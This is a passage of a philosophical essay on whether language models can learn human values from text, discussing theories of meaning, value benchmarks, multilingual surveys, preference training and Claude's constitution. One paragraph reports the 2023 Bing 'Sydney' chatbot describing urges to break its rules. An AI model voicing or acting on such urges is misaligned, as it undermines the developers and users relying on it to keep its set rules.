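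A week later, everyone plays again and loses the last piece to a partner. The researchers then offer each player a choice of remedies: extra money, a new partner, or having the piece removed so that she can put it back herself. The choice gives some idea of what people are angry about. Asking how angry they are would not be enough, since a word might make them angrier just as a loud noise would. Someone who turns down the money to put the piece back seems to have a definite grievance that payment does not settle.

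If the word only gives access to a grievance that people already had, then even before any training players should have favoured putting the piece back, and the group that learned to sort should do about as well as the group that learned the word. If the word is one cause among others, some other experience, such as watching a respected player refuse the money, should produce the same grievance. On the constitutive reading, people given these substitutes will be annoyed but content to be paid, and only those who can describe what happened to them will want the piece back.

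Half the players should also rehearse digits during this second session. If rehearsing digits prevents the grievance only when players do it while learning, then words helped to form the grievance but players no longer need them to feel it, as seemed to be true of the judge. If rehearsing digits a week later also removes the grievance, then the word still has an effect at that point, although it might only sustain the grievance without being part of it. Repeated failure to produce the grievance in any other way would make that less likely, but could not rule it out.

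The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as the same grievance. A player who never learned the word might take the money and then refuse ever to play with that partner again. A designative theorist could say that she resents the same thing the others do but took the money anyway, while a follower of Taylor could say that she has only taken a dislike to her partner. The researchers could not tell from the key she pressed which theorist was right.

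## What can a system learn about human values from text?

A language model learns about people mainly from what they have written. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the process in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Developers divide a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model estimates how likely each token is to come next. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" a high probability. A program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its estimates, so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. Training often covers trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. Even the first stage can teach the model something about values. It will be better at continuing "He left his mother in hospital and went to the races,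 which was" if it has learned what people tend to call selfish.

### Nine texts in eleven

On a designative theory, people have their values whether or not they write about them, and texts are evidence of those values as footprints are evidence of deer. The main problem is that some people write more than others. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's adults believe that grown children have a duty to take in their elderly parents, 40 per cent believe they have no such duty, and the believers write about it three times as often. For every 100 adults, the 60 believers write 180 texts in the time that the other 40 people write 40. So 82 per cent of the texts (180 of 220) favour the duty, and anyone who treated that as the share of adults would badly overestimate its support. If the system's developers know how much more the believers write, they can count each of the believers' texts as a third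 of a text and recover the true figure of 60 per cent.

The correction depends on a fact that nobody could learn by counting the texts. If only a third of adults believed in the duty, but wrote about it nine times as often as everyone else, they would also produce 82 per cent of the texts. To find out which country they were dealing with, the developers would have to question a sample of adults, including people who never write anything, and allow for people who write what they think others want to read. Pollsters routinely deal with problems like these, and they assume that there is a right answer.

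An expressive theorist would question that assumption. Suppose a columnist in the same country starts calling women who look after their parents at home "unpaid nurses", and the phrase catches on. Some readers who had thought of this work as a child's duty begin to see it as a job that brothers leave to their sisters. A year later, only 50 per cent of adults believe in the duty. The columnist's wording has changed the figure that the developers wanted to infer from people's writing.

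So far, this is no threat to the designative theory. Values change, and a survey could correctly find 60 per cent agreement one year and 50 per cent the next. To challenge the theory, the expressive theorist must show that it fails even on a single day. Suppose pollsters ask half of their sample whether children have a duty to take in their parents, and on the same day ask the other half whether daughters should be their parents' unpaid nurses. They get 60 per cent agreement with the first question and 35 per cent with the second. For people with a settled view, it seems right to say that the second question is loaded. But a man who has never thought about the matter may form a view in the words of whichever question he gets, in which case there was no earlier view for a better question to uncover. He might also answer differently if he were asked in his mother's kitchen. For people like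 him, there is no figure to recover until someone fixes the vocabulary and the occasion.

After developers settle on a precise question, such as how many adults would accept the word "duty" on a questionnaire this year, they still have to correct for who writes the most. The expressive theory therefore adds a difficulty to the one that the designative theory already faces, and how serious the added difficulty is depends on the value. Few people need a pollster's wording to know what they think of setting fire to a cat, but many more could be unsure what they owe their parents.

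### The swagger and the rule book

The expressive theory also gives a reason for optimism, because text contains part of any value that words help to make. Hospital forms, court judgments and patients' complaints contain the terms patients and surgeons use to hold one another to informed consent, as well as reports that people believe in it. A model trained on these texts has something like the rule book of a game as well as spectators' reports.

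There is also a more practical case for optimism. People rely on far more values than they could list. Even someone buying a kettle may care about its price, safety, looks and manufacturer without being able to say how much each matters. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, concludes that nobody could program human values into a machine explicitly, but that language models absorb many of them from text. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, goes further, arguing that no system could robustly share people's aims without language. He compares the problem to hiring a mechanic. The car's owner and the mechanic may want different things, and the owner can't tell whether the car needs new parts. He argues that such problems come mostly from one side knowing what the other doesn't, and that only language can convey enough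 to solve the complicated ones. This argument doesn't depend on Taylor's theory, though, because it treats language as a way of passing on information about aims that people already have, which is the designative picture.

The pessimistic inference starts from Taylor's claim that words rest on bodily enactment, like the bikers' swagger, and on a shared way of life. Text can only describe a swagger, so if a boy has to see the walk, and perhaps try it, to understand what is admirable about it, a model trained only on text will miss that part. Adding video would supply the sight of the walk, but not the experience of trying it and risking being laughed at.

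Heylighen makes a biological argument for this pessimism. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and they have evolved ways of telling good conditions from bad ones, such as a sense of taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, and would simply stop if the power failed. He therefore says that models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. This may well be true, but it doesn't settle what a model can learn about people's values, since a vet can know what is good for a horse without sharing its appetite for hay.

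It is harder to say whether anything could understand disgrace without ever having risked it. Locke thought that a reader could learn the word "parricide" from a book, but that a blind man could never learn "scarlet" that way. "Disgrace", like "parricide", is made up of other ideas, such as failing in front of people whose respect one wants. But a model would have to learn those ideas from text as well.

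### Justice and Marion Starlight

This is a version of what philosophers call the grounding problem. Someone who knows no Hungarian could not learn it from a Hungarian dictionary, because the dictionary defines Hungarian words only with other Hungarian words. Millière and Buckner report that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a similar argument to conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

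One reply is that a word gets its meaning from its role among other words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, point out that "justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to what it stands for. People understand it through its connections with ideas like desert, punishment and fairness, and text is full of evidence about those connections. On this view, value words should be among the easier ones to learn from text, and "scarlet" among the harder. Brandom's view that "wrong" gets its meaning from its role in reasoning supports the same conclusion.

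But the philosopher Ned Block, who developed the idea of meaning as role, included roles that begin in perception and end in action. A girl who understands "unfair" can see that her brother has cut the cake unevenly and reach for the larger piece. A model that learns which words tend to occur together also may not learn which claims support which. "Justice" often appears near "peace", but a just settlement may leave everyone furious. These objections weaken the reply but don't defeat it, because much of what people do with "unjust" is argue, and arguments consist of words. The reply is less convincing for "macho", because people who use that word also have to recognise macho behaviour when they see it, such as a way of walking.

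Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a model's words can mean anything even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. They imagine a loose page of a biography blowing into a faulty photocopier. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the biographer used it to refer to him. Models mostly write new sentences instead of copying old ones, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these sentences can still inherit their meaning from human writing, which supplies both the words and the sense they make together. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. If they are right, "cruel" can have its usual meaning in a model's answer, though the model may never have disapproved of anything.

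New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the name can't have inherited that reference. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the example is some evidence that models have intentions.

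Text is nearly enough for learning about human values. Historians learn what the Romans admired from books, even though books can't admire anything. A model's intentions would matter more if it were to help make a value, but they would not be sufficient. Although a single speaker can give Robespierre a new name, a new standard is in force only when people hold one another to it.

### Can a chatbot apologise?

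In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that chatbots cannot take part in this kind of activity. He draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people who talk to understand one another implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right to say it in the circumstances, and that they mean it. When the woman who broke her promise says "sorry", her friend could object that she kept the promise, that she should be apologising to his wife, or that she is only trying to keep the peace. Monti argues that these claims require, respectively, contact with the world, social relations with other people, and an inner life. He thinks chatbots have none of these, so they perform like speakers without being fully competent ones.

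Monti's second argument is that people can question the norms they follow and act differently, while a chatbot cannot revise the rules its developers give it. He then draws on Taylor's idea of strong evaluation, in which people work out together what they want and who they are, using a language of worthy and unworthy. Chatbots supply that language without taking part in the process, and Monti fears that this lets whoever controls the chatbots capture a community's values.

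His premise about contact with the world looks too strong. Millière and Buckner describe a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had been flipped, the model's next moves fitted the altered board. The model had learned a usable representation of the board from the moves alone, although later research suggests that this representation was a loose collection of rules of thumb. Human values are much less orderly than Othello, but the example shows that a system trained only on symbols can represent something beyond them.

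In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about values. They used Chinese news reports to create dilemmas in which one option upholds a value, such as integrity or patriotism, and the other sacrifices it. For each of four models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), they calculated the average difference between the internal activity that the two kinds of option produced. Adding this difference to a model's activity while it answered raised its agreement with the value-upholding options by 5.87 points on average, from starting scores mostly between 80 and 94. Differences calculated from Chinese text also worked in the five other languages tested.

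These models therefore seem to have internal states that carry information about values, affect their answers, and don't depend on one language. It is less clear which values the states represent. The rejected options put personal or short-term gain first, so the difference may reflect selfishness in general more than a lack of patriotism or integrity. A model can also represent a value without holding it, as a historian can understand Roman honour without wanting to live by it.

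Monti also says flatly that chatbots have no subjective states, but the evidence doesn't settle this. Some researchers have tried to detect what a model takes to be true by training a simple program to read its internal activity. According to Millière and Buckner, such programs did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on, so they had presumably picked up something other than belief. This failure shows that the method is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the models had beliefs.

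The premise about questioning norms is partly right. In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) analyse a notorious 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot politely declined to reveal its code name, and when Roose guessed "Sydney", it asked how he knew. Later it described urges to break its rules, so a chatbot can at least produce the words of someone who contests a norm. Jones and colleagues credit it with communicative competence, the ability to converse in a culturally appropriate way. They note that it apologised for not answering a question, while Roose ignored several of its questions without comment. They think that people and chatbots can make meaning together even if the chatbot has no inner life.

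Their disagreement with Monti is partly about words, because he requires much more of a competent speaker. But Sydney does differ from a person who argues herself out of a rule. The person may live differently from then on, whereas talking to a chatbot does not ordinarily change its weights, as Heylighen points out. Monti is right about this difference as long as developers build chatbots that way. It is not a permanent consequence of learning from text, since some systems already have added memory and adjust their behaviour in response to feedback.

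Monti's strongest premise is the one about social relations. If a chatbot gives a traveller the wrong time for the last train and then writes "I'm sorry", she has the words of an apology, but nobody owes her anything, except perhaps the company that runs the chatbot. The chatbot has no friendship with her to repair and no standing among her acquaintances to lose. It might still have learned from novels and advice columns when one person owes another an apology. Monti's argument therefore counts much more against treating chatbots as partners in working out what to value than against using them to find out what people already value.

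### What the user really wanted

Models may pick out people's values, or only features that happen to go with them. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing models a series of choices that fitted both explanations. For example, a user might always prefer an AI tool that avoided harm and wrote formally to one that was fair and wrote informally. The model then had to predict whether the same user would choose a tool that avoided harm but wrote informally, or one that was fair but wrote formally.

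They tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and two sizes of Llama 3. On average, the models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The scores ran from 23 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Forty examples of the user's choices helped no more than five. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33 per cent, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25.

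This is a consistent bias towards surface features, but it isn't an error rate, because the examples also fit a user who simply likes formal writing. When Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their materials, people predicted the expected choice 91 per cent of the time, but they already knew which value the user preferred. Models also did well when told which values the options embodied, so they could recognise a value but seldom used it to explain a user's choices. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores may no longer be typical. The test also measures what a model infers from a few examples in a prompt, which could differ from what it learned in training.

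The benchmark assumes that values and surface features can be cleanly separated. Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest shallow preferences, which people then rated. One suggestion was a preference for formal or informal forms of address. Taylor would hardly call this shallow. A doctor who calls an elderly patient by her first name may put them on a footing she finds insulting, and a patient who always chooses doctors who say "Mrs Hughes" may care about respect. Here, a model that followed the form of address would have captured at least part of the value. This defence doesn't apply to many other features, such as whether a tool adapts to its user or always works the same way.

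### The same question in Arabic

When four language models were asked about values in different languages, their answers changed but hardly moved closer to those of people who spoke each language. One might expect a model questioned in Arabic to answer more like Arabic speakers if a people's values are partly contained in their language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. They put the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing only the language moved the models' answers by between 0.105 and 0.137 on average. The largest move towards speakers' answers was 0.012, for Gemini, and Qwen's answers moved 0.034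 further away.

The models came closer to the survey results when Wedgwood and colleagues asked them to predict how a person from a particular country would answer. GPT-5.4's average distance from the results fell from 0.343 to 0.270. It could not have fallen to zero, because GPT-5.4 gave a single answer to each question and people in every country disagree. Claude improved much less, by 0.019. For most of these models, then, training had supplied more information about what Egyptians or Indians value than their answers reflected when someone merely wrote to them in Arabic or Hindi. This is roughly what we would expect from the designative theory, with text serving as evidence that a model can use when asked for a forecast.

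*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used personal dilemmas instead, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Jeripity Venkata told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash which country the user came from, and wrote in either English or that country's main language. On a five-point scale, using the local language made Claude's advice 0.144 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.139 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4's did not change significantly. If writing in Hindi simply brought out the values of Hindi speakers, it should not push two models in opposite directions.

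Across all conditions, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. That figure is shaky, because Jeripity Venkata compared advice about arranged marriage with people's attitudes to divorce, and two other language models did the scoring. Japan was the one exception, where the models treated users as more group-minded than survey answers suggest. He blames old stereotypes in the training text. If he is right, this is the sampling problem again, because too much of that text was written by outsiders or in earlier decades.

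Other studies also find that language matters, but seldom in the way a simple version of the optimistic inference predicts. In the dilemmas about Chinese values, Mistral 7B scored 91.36 in Russian but 63.55 in Chinese, the language in which one would expect those values to have the most support. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from stories in 14 languages. For nearly all the models, the morals were more alike across languages than people's were, and for one story GPT-4o used "justice" or its equivalent in 12 of the 14. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that GPT and DeepSeek models responded differently to English and Chinese prompts on a few of the cultural dimensions it measured, but not on most.

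Some of the differences may have little to do with values. Mistral 7B learned mainly from English text and may just be worse at following a dilemma in Chinese. Even strong models are less accurate in some languages than in others. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested how accurately models judge the values in a text. GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages, and Claude Opus 4.6's differed by less than 12.

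*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about all such tests. Khan and colleagues gave survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They kept the wording of each question but reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of a phrase. These trivial changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the typical difference between countries in the human data. In another experiment, GPT-4o had to compare saving lives in different countries. It favoured some nationalities when it had to choose, but picked "no preference" every time that option was offered.

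They did not vary the language of the prompt, and they measured shifts differently from Wedgwood and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But anyone who finds that a model's answers change in Arabic should first check how much they change when the options appear in reverse order. The instability doesn't support an expressive theory either, because the theory predicts that people's values may shift when they find new words for what matters to them, and moving "strongly agree" to the bottom of a list doesn't give them any.

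The multilingual surveys also provide little evidence about the words for which Taylor's claim is most plausible. Wedgwood and colleagues chose questions that make sense in many countries, and a question about the importance of religion loses little in translation. A better test would use a word like the Chinese *xiao*, usually translated as "filial piety". Researchers could describe a son who pays for an excellent nursing home but never visits, and a daughter who moves back in with her father and quarrels with him every evening. They could then ask Chinese speakers and a model which is more *xiao*, and why. They would need enough unfamiliar cases that the model could not rely on answers it had already read. If the model agreed with the Chinese speakers about as often as they agreed with one another, it would be hard to deny that it had learned to use the word from text. The researchers would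 have to judge from its reasons whether it had also learned why a father might prefer the quarrels, as they would with a foreigner who had read a great deal about China but never been there.

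## What do current methods of aligning AI assume about value words?

A model could use *xiao* as well as any Chinese speaker and still give advice that would horrify a Chinese father. Developers therefore train models further to act on the values people want them to have, a process called alignment. They collect people's choices between answers or write down the values they want, and sometimes label a model's answers to see which values appear. Few developers mean to take sides between Locke and Herder, but each method assumes some view of what words like "honest" and "kind" mean.

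### The blunt answer and the gentle one

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she has to invite her estranged brother to her wedding. The chatbot writes a blunt answer and a gentle one, and the developers ask people which is better. In the best-known form of preference training, they use many such choices to build a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, relates the scores to the choices. If *g* is the gentle answer's score and *b* the blunt one's, the probability that a rater chooses the gentle answer is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *g*)). So if three raters in four choose it, *g* must be about 1.1 higher than *b*.

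If an equally large group of raters who grew up among plain speakers joins and splits three to one the other way, half of all the raters prefer each answer, and the difference between the scores is zero. Raters who had no opinion and tossed a coin would produce the same result. Developers can tell these cases apart by fitting separate scores for each group, but they still assume that every group has a definite preference before anyone asks.

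In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace this assumption to the economic theory of revealed preference, according to which an observer can infer what people value from what they choose. A choice is then much like a word in Locke's theory, an outward sign of something already in the person's mind. The data contain almost no value words. Developers may use them earlier, when they ask raters which answer is more "harmless", but each rater then has to decide what "harmless" means, and the data record only which answer she picked.

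In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object that choices mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. Someone who puts his career before his friends makes the same choices whether he is ambitious or under pressure from his parents. Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices people make when addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody then has to decide what counts as addiction or enough information, and a ranking of preferences cannot settle that. They add that even choosing which questions to ask takes some understanding of values. To find out whether a person has integrity, a researcher must already know that it shows when a promise has become hard to keep.

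These are good objections to treating preferences as a complete account of values, but preference training has one advantage that an expressive theorist should appreciate. A rater can prefer the gentle answer without being able to say what is better about it, just as a boy can pick up the bikers' idea of toughness before anyone has called them macho. The rater's choice may reflect a concern she has never put into words. But if she later worked out that the gentle answer was condescending, the developers would learn of her new view only if they asked her again.

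### Ninety-four papers

To find out how common this approach is, Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback. They kept the 94 in which values were a central concern and answered a fixed set of questions about each. In 79 per cent of these papers, the researchers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. In 82 per cent they used preferences as a proxy for values, and in 9 per cent they started from principles. In 91 per cent they did not say which group's values they meant.

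The figure for preferences is probably too high for alignment research as a whole, because all four starting papers involve learning from people's preferences, and researchers who cite them are likely to do the same. The sample also stops in 2024. A missing definition is not always a fault, since people use "cruel" competently without being able to define it. On Herder's view that meaning is usage, the 82 per cent figure is more informative than the 79 per cent figure, because it shows how the researchers used the word "values".

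Smart and colleagues also classified 66 per cent of the papers as having a "thin" conception of values and only 3 per cent as having a "thick" one. They called a conception thick if it described values as part of the life of a particular society, a definition that draws more on anthropology than on philosophers' discussions of words like "cruel". A paper about making a model honest could therefore count as thin. The result is also weak evidence, because the annotators agreed on whether a paper was thin or thick only 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.5 per cent for preferences or principles. (Smart and colleagues put agreement at around 85 per cent overall, but the figures they list for the separate questions average about 70.) The annotators were trained and had a written definition, so their disagreement may mean that the label covers too much.

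### Authentic marketing

Researchers who label values in text have to decide which labels to use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had a Claude model create the labels. They took 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended on more than facts. The model then named the values of Claude and the user in each conversation. It could infer Claude's values from the advice Claude gave, but it could list only the values that users had stated. This produced 3,307 labels for Claude's values and 2,483 for users'.

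The most common label for users was "authenticity", which appeared in 3.8 per cent of the conversations. The tasks that most often received it were creating marketing content, writing fiction, and preparing material to advance a career. People who value authenticity can want different things. A novelist wants her dialogue to sound authentic, a man gives up a career because it isn't really him, and an advertiser may only want customers to feel that a brand is authentic, whether or not it is.

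Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8 per cent of the time, so the labels were seldom plainly wrong. But it is easier to accept a label than to find the best one, and the teacher who mistook his envy for indignation would have accepted "fairness" for years. The list does preserve some differences of context, such as the difference between "patient autonomy" and "team autonomy". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting a conversation this way simplifies the values in it, and that short English labels may misrepresent other cultures. The list includes "filial piety", but a reader cannot tell from the label whether it applies to the daughter who quarrels with her father every evening.

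Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, used a fixed list instead, the 19 basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed as common to all cultures. They trained classifiers on English sentences from news articles and political manifestos, most of them machine translations. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the sentences that express a value and seldom picks others by mistake. Their classifiers scored about 0.73 at detecting whether a sentence expressed any value. That is only slightly better than the 0.67 they would have got by labeling every sentence as expressing a value, since about half the sentences did. Their best system averaged 0.332 at telling the 19 values apart.

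The scores for separate values varied widely. A simpler version of the classifier scored 0.578 for concern for nature, which only 2 per cent of sentences expressed, but just 0.218 for freedom of action, which was more common. Yeste and Rosso explain that people write about nature in distinctive words such as "climate" and "conservation", whereas freedom of action has no vocabulary of its own. Humility had the lowest score, 0.021, but only 31 of the 14,569 test sentences expressed it, so the score is weak evidence about the value itself.

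Yeste and Rosso give "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have" as one example of humility. A grandmother might say this humbly at the end of a meal. An employer might say it to staff who have asked for a pay rise, and nobody would call him humble. Yeste and Rosso used small models that could run on one ordinary graphics card. Today's largest models would probably do better, but no model could tell from this sentence alone whether the grandmother or the employer had said it.

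A fixed list also limits what researchers can learn about changes in values. When readers began to call women who cared for their parents "unpaid nurses", a classifier with Schwartz's values could have shown fewer sentences about tradition and more about equality, but not that people had a new complaint. With an open list, a model could add a label for the complaint, provided it did not classify it under an existing label such as "fairness".

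### Expressing and shaping

Developers can also write down the values they want in ordinary language. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text", and they think it leaves too much to the model. Suppose a model is instructed to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving him the answers would help him pass, refusing might help him learn, and explaining the ideas without giving the answers might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which the model should do. If the developers later add "be safe", they cannot easily predict how the model will combine the two instructions.

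Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a much longer text of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and credits several Claude models as co-authors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the company's earlier guidelines to new situations. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), the new version relies more on principles than on rigid rules, but keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the text in training to produce examples and to rank the model's responses.

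The criticism of "be helpful" applies only partly to a constitution that gives reasons. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from their criticism because lawyers have precedents and agreed ways of interpreting a statute. Such a constitution is closer to law than a slogan is, since a model given reasons for being helpful can use them to decide how to respond when a student wants exam answers. But the reasons are also made of words, so the developers are relying on the model to have learned from human writing roughly what people mean by "honest" and "fair". That is reasonable if meaning is usage, but riskier for words that different groups use differently, because the model's interpretation then depends on whose writing it learned from.

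Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, quote the constitution's claim that it "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". They add that its primary audience is Claude, and that Anthropic tries to instil values by discussing the reasons for them with the model. This sounds like Taylor's view, but it can also be read as a simple causal claim. Training on the text changes the model's weights, much as an architect's drawings shape a house without becoming part of it.

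On the stronger reading, a model that has learned to describe itself as honest is honest in a different way from one that has only learned to avoid saying false things. Developers could look for a difference by training two models on the same good answers, giving only one the description, and comparing them in situations the answers didn't cover. If both behaved alike, the description would have added nothing to the examples. If only the model with the description admitted that its silence had been misleading, the description would have had an effect, but it might still have only caused the model's honesty rather than being part of it.

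### A grammar for values

Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would fall between a bare ranking and free text. Such a model would define what kind of thing can count as a value without prescribing which values people should have. They compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can build sentences but not what they can say.

They describe several ways to add this structure, which developers could combine. A system could accept only criteria that are part of living well, not those that merely serve some further end, such as getting rich. It could count a rule as a norm only if a community accepts it or uses it to cooperate. It could check whether a supposed value, such as honesty, still looks good from many people's points of view. Or it could accept a new value only if it improves on an old one.

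Taylor's influence is clearest in the last of these. Edelman and colleagues cite him for the idea that one value improves on another when it corrects an error or an omission. They take the related idea that a broader value can settle a conflict between narrower ones from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may realize that respect for the person she is talking to is what matters, and use that to decide when to be frank and when to keep quiet. This resembles Taylor's own account of how people argue about values.

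Their main working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which three of them developed earlier. In one case, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible." The interviewer asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, and some of them then named considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a network, the "moral graph", and used it to find the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if the group had not considered their own value the wisest.

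It is less clear that the interviews uncovered what people had valued all along. Edelman and colleagues regard the opening answers as slogans with a value underneath. This will often be right, but a devout woman could reply that obeying scripture is part of living well, and that she would send the girl to a mentor because a mentor would tell the girl what scripture says. If the method records only that she would choose a mentor, it omits her reason. The 89 per cent figure doesn't settle this, because people can think a procedure fair without thinking that it described them correctly.

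Edelman and colleagues admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. It is also unclear whether a fixed structure can, even in principle, hold values that change when people articulate them. The comparison with grammar gives a partial answer, because a structure can stay the same while its contents change. English needed no new grammar for "informed consent", and a moral graph could similarly record that patients moved from wanting a good bedside manner to wanting surgeons to ask them first.

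But the graph records the results of articulation, and Humboldt would have called it a product, not an activity. Suppose the teacher had told an interviewer, before he thought of the word "envy", that he paid attention to whether the rich did their share. The graph would contain that value and perhaps connect it with others. After his drive home, he would answer differently, and he would also think his earlier answer had partly misdescribed him. The researchers could interview him again and add an arrow from the old value to the new one. But they couldn't have worked out the new value from the first interview, because he had not yet found it.

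A more serious risk is that the structure could exclude a new value because it doesn't yet look like one. When the patient first said "He should have asked me", a careful interviewer might have classed it as a complaint about one surgeon. Many new standards probably begin as such complaints. The grammar does little harm when researchers use it to organise what people say, and they can revise it when it doesn't fit. But a system that uses it to decide whose concerns to ignore could exclude the cases in which the constitutive claim is most plausible.

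### Healthy boundaries

Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant whose user says he is interested in healthy living. The assistant finds out that he cares more about vitality and enjoying exercise than about better test results. But if he had never thought about it, he might agree to "vitality" just because it sounds attractive. Edelman and colleagues themselves make this criticism of text-based systems, warning that such systems can treat their own suggestions as proof of what a user values. The same criticism applies to interviews by a language model.

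Monti thinks this could happen to a whole community. He draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value capture", in which a person whose values are rich or still forming enters a setting that offers a simpler, explicit version of them, and ends up reasoning with that version alone. For example, a keen reader who joins a website that counts the books they finish may start choosing short ones. Monti thinks chatbots could capture values more subtly, because they can adapt their language to each user instead of offering everyone the same measure. The companies and governments that control them could then influence the words citizens use to work out what they want. He calls this domination, which Philip Pettit defines as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices.

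For chatbots to capture people's values, they would have to favour some value words consistently, and people would have to take up those words and keep using them with one another. The words would also have to change what people judge and do, and crowd out other ways of talking. The first condition is doubtful given Monti's own description of chatbots' moral language as erratic and heavily dependent on context. Erratic language might confuse a community, but it probably would not push its values in one direction. Monti can answer that developers are able to impose a direction, and that this ability is enough for domination on Pettit's definition. That answer supports his charge of domination, but it does not show that anybody's values have been captured.

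Monti offers no measurements, and Huang and colleagues provide only indirect evidence. Five labels (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) made up nearly 24 per cent of the values they found on Claude's side, while users' values were more spread out. This is consistent with a chatbot favouring certain values, but the two sides are not strictly comparable, because the labelling model could infer Claude's values but not the users'. Claude also may not have used the words in the labels.

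In supportive exchanges where the user had shown a value, Claude and the user were given the same value label 20.1 per cent of the time. This would give Monti some support if users had picked up the value from Claude, but would suggest that chatbots mostly repeat people's own words to them if Claude had picked it up from users. Huang and colleagues usually assume that Claude picked it up, since the user speaks first, but they did not record who voiced a value first or follow users after the conversation ended.

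To measure how chatbots affect people's vocabulary, researchers would need to study what people say without a chatbot's help. Published writing is poor evidence because a chatbot may have written some of it. If "delve" became more common in scientific papers, the reason might only be that scientists were using chatbots to write them. Recordings of unscripted conversation would be better, especially if researchers could compare people who started using chatbots at different times. Even in those recordings, a rise in "delve" would not be evidence of a change in values, because the word doesn't describe anything people admire or resent.

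A designative theorist will say that the same could be true of value words. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" was an especially common label when people asked Claude for relationship advice. Suppose a woman's mother keeps dropping in without warning. The woman asks a chatbot what to do, reads about healthy boundaries, and soon uses the phrase with her friends. She may have wanted her mother to ring first for years. If so, only her wording has changed, and a researcher who counted phrases would wrongly report a change in her values.

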